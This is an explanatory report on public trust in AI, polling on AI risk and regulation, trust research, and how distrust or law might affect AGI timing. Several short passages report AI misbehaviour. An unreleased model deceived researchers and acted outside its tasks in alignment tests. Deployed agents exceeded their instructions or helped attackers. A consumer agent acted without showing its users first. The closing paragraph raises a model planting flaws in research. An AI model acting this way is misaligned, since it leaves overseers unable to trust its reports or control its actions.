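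Both results can be accurate. Google's survey made people choose between progress and protection, while the Associated Press and NORC let them call both important. The word "workers" probably also attracts more sympathy than "industries".

Edelman, by contrast, has a commercial reason to emphasize distrust, because it advises companies that want the public to trust them more. In 2025 it surveyed people about AI in Brazil, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its chief executive, Edelman (2025), described deep unease about jobs and little understanding of how AI benefits ordinary consumers. Other pollsters' results support him on jobs.

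The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asked people in 33 of them about AI in public services. Its report, *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), found that more than four in ten believed AI could help governments improve services or cut costs. Fewer were confident that their government would put safeguards in place, such as privacy protection and human oversight.

### Experts and the public

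Experts are more optimistic about AI's effects than the public is. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel in April and May 2026 how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. Among AI experts, 57.5% expected a positive effect, compared with 42.0% of the public. Answers about particular effects varied more.

| Expectation | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
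|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on the United States will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Self-interest seems unlikely to explain the experts' optimism, even though some of them work in the industry. Superforecasters were even more optimistic, and most of them presumably have no stake in the industry. Experts also agreed with the public that AI would damage relationships, which people promoting a product would be unlikely to say.

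The public's 42.0% is surprisingly high. In Pew's February survey, which also asked about the next 20 years, only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society. The 26-point difference between these two samples of the public is larger than the 15.5-point difference between experts and the public on the institute's panel. Some of the 26 points may be due to Pew's middle answer, which 31% chose. People who agree to answer detailed questions about AI forecasts may also be more interested in AI than most. The true gap between experts and ordinary Americans could therefore be larger than the institute's figures suggest, or smaller if a middle answer would have drawn away more experts than members of the public.

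### Does the public think AGI is near?

The institute's survey gives the best indirect evidence. The public's median date for AI reaching an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success was 2037, seven years later than the experts' median. But the public's forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of three hours, only slightly below the experts' forecast.

The public's two median answers imply that the length of task AI can handle would double about every seven years after 2026. This figure is approximate, because different people may have given the median answer to each question. The doubling time METR has measured is only months. Few members of the public have heard of METR's benchmark, so they probably did not have a growth rate in mind. But many people seem to expect AI to keep improving slowly from its current level, which would put AGI a long way off.

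The public also expects AI to have less impact than experts do. On the institute's impact scale, where electricity is 8, the public's average forecast for AI by 2040 was 7.25, while the experts' was about 8.

Even so, on average across 32 countries, 66% of respondents told Ipsos that AI would profoundly change their daily lives in the next three to five years, and 54% said it already had. In Quinnipiac's March poll, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. People can believe this without expecting AGI. For example, a phone that could book dental appointments and dispute insurance claims would change daily life a good deal without meeting any published definition of AGI.

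People can also fear AI without expecting AGI. In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Roser interprets this as most Americans believing there is such a risk. That is fair, but the question asked only about what AI "could potentially" do, so people could be somewhat concerned without expecting it to happen soon, or at all. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves.

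### Do people want superintelligence built?

Most Americans seem not to want superintelligent AI, at least under present conditions. In an October study from the communications firm Bryson Gillette, over half of voters opposed companies building it, as Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. A month earlier, 68% of voters backed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

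Support for stopping is much lower when people can choose something milder. When Quinnipiac gave Americans four options for what AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly concluded in September that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

A voter can consistently give both answers, because someone whose first choice is to slow down may still support a pause when the only alternative is to carry on as before. The bill also combines a pause with a ban, and some people may like one part much more than the other. So 68% is a reasonable guide to how many people would accept such a law if asked, and 30% to how many would choose to stop if they could pick any policy. Neither figure measures how strongly people feel.

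Conditions on AI development have much broader support than bans. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% would not. The question is better than most because it includes a downside, but slower development may sound like a benefit to the 64% of Americans who told the Associated Press and NORC that AI is developing too quickly. A question with a downside people dislike, such as waiting longer for a new medicine, would be a harder test of their support.

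The Associated Press and NORC surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. Democrats and Republicans were also about equally likely to consider technological innovation an important priority. Many people evidently want both innovation and control, but they didn't have to choose between the two when listing priorities.

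The parties differ more on how urgent the problem is. In the same survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. In a September poll for *The Economist*, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

Most Americans also don't trust one party over the other to handle AI. In the survey by the Associated Press and NORC, 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

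## Does greater capability earn greater trust, and could distrust change the timing?

Greater capability has earned AI some trust, though less than its developers may have hoped. People also want to know whose interests a system serves and whether it will stay within its instructions, and higher test scores don't show either. These doubts probably slow the use of AI more than its development, unless legislators pass laws in response.

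### Ability, goodwill and integrity

The standard account of trust comes from research on organizations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else. Whether that person deserves trust depends on three qualities. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how far the truster believes the other person wants to do them good. Integrity is keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable.

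A shop owner would want a manager with ability, integrity and kindness. A manager who is brilliant at buying stock but takes bribes from suppliers would ruin the shop, and so would an honest, kind one who can't add.

Benchmark results are mainly evidence of ability, and only in the domain tested. A model's proof of a famous conjecture gives the owner of a lemonade stand little reason to think the model can set prices well, and no reason to think it won't favor suppliers that pay its developer. Whether a model can have goodwill is debatable, but the company that trains it has its own interests.

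Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides how far people rely on automation when they can't fully understand it. Nearly everyone who uses a language model is in that position. Lee and See call it misuse when people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse when people reject automation that could do the job. Calibrated trust avoids both because it matches what the system can do.

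Trusting an agent too much or too little can cost money. Suppose an agent issues refunds, a wrong refund costs the shop $40, and a check costs $2 of the owner's time and catches every error. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 2/40, or 5%. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time but the owner thinks it is wrong 2% of the time, she won't check, and will lose an average of $4 per refund when a check would have cost $2. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time but she thinks it is wrong 20% of the time, she will spend $2 on each check to avoid an average loss of 40 cents.

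If accuracy improved from 90% to 96%, she could stop checking refunds. She would still check tax returns if a mistake there cost $4,000, because checking would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.05%. People who keep checking a much better model may therefore be sensible to do so.

### Seeing a machine make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people chose between human forecasts and a statistical model's. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some saw the model make 15 practice forecasts, some made their own, some did both and some did neither. All then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus, $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the truth.

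Using the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts had less confidence in it and chose it less often than those who had not. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model and a person make forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Watching people make bigger mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to rely on people.

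In the first experiment, the model's practice forecasts missed by 23 percentiles on average, so participants had good reason to be unimpressed. But they seem to have compared the model with a perfect forecaster rather than with the actual alternative, their own judgment, which missed by 27.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people who had not seen an algorithm's record preferred its advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then change their guess. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people. They measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

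weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. At those rates, someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. The preference also appeared when participants predicted song popularity and romantic attraction. Researchers who study judgment expected the opposite for attraction.

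In another experiment, 88% of participants preferred to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, and 66% preferred it to their own. National security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and they forecast less accurately than ordinary participants when both groups had the algorithm's advice.

These findings are compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' results, because participants in those experiments who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. People seem to start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see mistakes. This is awkward for developers, because people who use an algorithm will see its mistakes. Even if an agent fails only once in a hundred jobs, someone who gives it one job a day will see it fail three or four times a year.

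### Mistakes people don't notice

A forecaster's mistakes become obvious once the true answer is known, but a chatbot's user may never learn the right answer, and the chatbot's explanation can sound convincing even when it is wrong.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were correct. Participants saw each question and the model's explanation, but not the probability the model assigned to its answer. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

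Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored 59–60% on the measure Rabanser and colleagues used for agents' confidence, where guessing gives 50%. The models' own probabilities scored 75–78%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

The choice of questions may partly explain participants' overconfidence in the models. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50–63% of them right. Participants who expected the models' usual accuracy would therefore have been overconfident. But the choice of questions does not explain why participants could hardly tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

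People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure", and their confidence matched accuracy better when such wording reflected the model's own probabilities. Developers could therefore improve the calibration of people's confidence without making a model more capable, although participants' own answers to the questions did not become more accurate.

These experiments used models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch, because someone who has just read fifty correct answers has little reason to check the next one. People can therefore abandon a good system after seeing it make a mistake, and rely on a worse one because they didn't notice its mistakes.

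### Has trust risen as AI has improved?

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from two decades of experiments with 76,142 people. On average, people were slightly averse to AI (by 0.21 standard deviations). This aversion has shrunk over time, especially in judgments of competence, and was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic experiments.

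This is good evidence that people have noticed AI's greater ability. It is weaker evidence about goodwill and integrity, because the decline was greatest for judgments of competence. Responses were also more negative in transport and public safety than in business, perhaps because mistakes in those two fields can kill people.

MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes another meta-analysis, of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, which suggests that ability is not enough to make people prefer AI. They preferred it to humans only when they thought that it was more capable and that the decision didn't have to take account of them as individuals. Many patients prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI system for diagnosing skin cancer, because they want someone to understand their circumstances.

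The two reviews have conflicting findings about robots. MIT Sloan reports that people like AI more when it has a physical form, as a robot waiter does, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots. Differences in the robots or the tasks might explain this.

Some people may not respond to evidence of ability at all. *Do people like algorithms?* reports that at least a third of people in the groups tested clearly preferred either a human or an algorithm, and brief information favoring the other did not change their preference. A higher benchmark score would probably not persuade them either.

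### Trusting agents to act

Most of these experiments were about advice, which people can ignore, whereas an agent acts for them, for example by sending an email or paying a bill. Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults with AI experience for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an agent to do. The table gives the results for all nine areas together and for three of them separately.

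| Area | Would hand over everything | Would hand over nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Personal finance | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 10.0% | 31.8% |
| All nine areas | 15.0% | 16.0% |

On a five-point scale, respondents' trust averaged 3.02 for an agent working alone, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human and an agent working together. Trust was lower only when no human was involved. The general public is probably warier, because 62% of the respondents had a positive attitude towards AI.

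People who trusted an agent more also wanted to automate more, by about half a point on a five-point scale for each extra point of trust. Trust may not be the cause, since people who are tired of a chore may come to trust an agent because they want it to do the chore for them.

People rarely hand a task over completely to an AI system they don't trust, and even when they trust it, they usually want to check its work. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports 392 trials in which participants could reject the AI's help, verify its work or delegate completely. They verified in 58.7% of trials and delegated completely in 12.2%. When trust was high, they still kept control in 79.3% of trials. These figures imply that participants delegated completely in about 21% of high-trust trials and 2% of low-trust trials.

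One reason may be that people care what an agent does as well as whether it succeeds. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students used a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. They gave it wide freedom when it was offering advice or the stakes were low, but wanted to confirm actions that other people would see and that they couldn't undo. When it exceeded what they would have authorized by acting without showing them first, they regretted delegating even if they rated the result a success. The study is small, and students may be unlike other users.

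### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good test of whether a safety record earns trust, because researchers can count crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis. The robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco.

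Waymo itself claims a more flattering 82% reduction in crashes that cause injuries, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The exact percentage is uncertain, but only a very large error could reverse the overall result.

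Public fear of self-driving cars has not closely followed their safety record. In yearly surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of US drivers afraid to ride in one was 55% in 2022, 68% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. The question covers all self-driving cars, so a crash involving one company can damage trust in another.

Personal experience can't teach people much about a risk this small. Someone who travels 12,000 miles a year would crash about once every 21 years at the human rate and once every 65 years at Waymo's. Regular passengers would probably notice no difference in a decade, so they have to rely on statistics or the news. Over 50 million miles, Waymo's rate means about 64 crashes, compared with about 203 at the human rate. Journalists can report each of those 64 crashes, but the reduction of 139 is visible only in statistics.

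If AI agents follow the same pattern, their reliability could improve for years before most people believe it. The comparison is imperfect because a mistaken refund is less frightening than a car crash, and because people use agents often enough to see many of their mistakes.

### Using AI despite distrusting it

Many people who would probably say they distrust AI companies use their agents anyway. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its competing agent, Muse, within a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*).

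Ten million users are under 3% of the two countries' population, so even if they all trusted Meta completely, that wouldn't contradict the polls. Setting up an account also doesn't show how much a person lets the agent do.

Programmers provide better evidence because they have used agents longer and more heavily. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and they give it more freedom as they gain experience.

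This looks like the opposite of what Dietvorst and colleagues found, since programmers see their agents make mistakes all the time. One explanation is that mistakes in code are often easy to find and undo. Another is that people who lost trust stopped using the tool, so the remaining experienced users would be mostly satisfied.

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy users give them. Its evidence includes METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take people nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, so users have good reason to keep supervising the model on such tasks.

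### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

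GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, but in tests it tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It was apparently more capable than its predecessor but less trustworthy. These faults matter more in a more capable agent, because people check its work less often and it can do more before anyone looks.

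OpenAI's decision is some evidence of its integrity, since it gave up a product it could have sold. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so outsiders have to take its word for how strict the standard is. Agents from several companies have also caused harm after release, by exceeding their instructions or helping attackers, and people may remember those cases better than a model they never used.

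OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in its place in mid-November. The decision briefly delayed public access to a new model but did not change when GPT-6.1 Astra was created. A stricter release standard can therefore delay public access to AGI without delaying its creation.

### Could distrust cut off money or computing power?

Distrust could slow development by reducing sales. Customers might refuse to use agents, or might spend so much time checking their work that they save little and won't pay much. AI companies would then have less money for computers, and investors would be less willing to make up the difference. Developers would also collect fewer records of agents doing messy jobs, and future models may need to learn from those records.

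Distrust would probably affect the timing only modestly, because available computing power has been tripling every year. If distrust permanently halved the amount developers could afford, but that amount still tripled every year, they would reach any given level about 7.6 months late, and AI progress would be delayed by at most that much. A lasting drop in the growth rate would matter more. If computing power only doubled each year, a tenfold increase would take 3.3 years instead of 2.1.

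So far, distrust has not prevented rapid growth in revenue. Programmers use agents heavily, and they have less reason than most people to worry about errors they can't detect. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion to AI has been shrinking. If that continues, distrust should become a weaker obstacle.

Local opposition to data centers can limit computing power more directly. A town can refuse a building permit even if its residents use chatbots every day. People may object to the noise, the water use or the effect on their electricity bills, so their opposition does not always mean they distrust AI.

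Developers can often build somewhere else. The International Energy Agency found that planned data centers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland already far exceed what the local grids can support (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). When power is that scarce, blocking one project may leave more electricity for another. Even if opposition removed a fifth of the computing power that developers would otherwise have, it would set them back about two and a half months at the current growth rate. Opposition would cause a delay of years only if it spread to most of the places with enough power.

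### Proposals to slow development

Law could have a larger effect, because it can stop even a company with plenty of customers and electricity. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call.

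*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the biggest companies would shape the rules to protect themselves (Axios, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

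The waiting period would directly slow the research feedback loop. At METR's latest pace, time horizons double in about 110 days, so each wait of two to three months would last between half and four-fifths of a doubling period. Three such waits before AGI would delay it by six to nine months in total, though the delay could be shorter if companies used the time for other useful research.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in ways that matter for timing:

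| Proposal | Main difference | Likely effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Small, unless the regulator blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval before release of an advanced model | Mostly on public access |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Could delay development itself |

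Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it at the beginning of 2027, they would start in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers before then, assuming no deliberate slowdown. If AGI is decades away, lawmakers have time to pass this law, find its faults and replace it. Ordinary legislation is therefore least likely to affect timing if AGI is very near.

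The Sanders and Casar bill for a pause and a ban on superintelligence goes further. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). If enacted and enforced, the bill could delay AGI in the United States while it remained in force. Developers in other countries could continue unless their governments agreed to similar limits.

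Public distrust alone can't explain this activity. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since 2023, but the strongest proposals came in 2026, after AI had become much more capable and people inside the companies had asked for limits. Distrust probably makes such laws easier to pass once politicians have another reason to act, which a serious accident could quickly give them.

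### Building AGI without public trust

A company doesn't need the public's trust to build an AGI and use it internally. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of its research and development, and neither customers nor voters had to approve that. If AGI means a system that can automate AI research, it could exist for months before anyone outside the company could distrust it.

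This reply is strongest for the next two or three years. A company that has already raised its money and built its data centers can continue despite public hostility. If AGI takes ten years, developers will have to keep raising money, finding electricity and persuading governments to let them continue, and each of these becomes harder if people think the companies are acting against the public's interests.

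Some definitions of AGI also depend on use. The expert panel that gave a median date of 2050 counts only commercially available systems, so a law against release could delay AGI under that definition even if a more capable system were already running in a laboratory.

Companies also have to decide how far to trust their own models. A model that deceives its developers in tests might plant a flaw in the research it helps with, so people have to check its work. That checking uses up some of the time the model saves.
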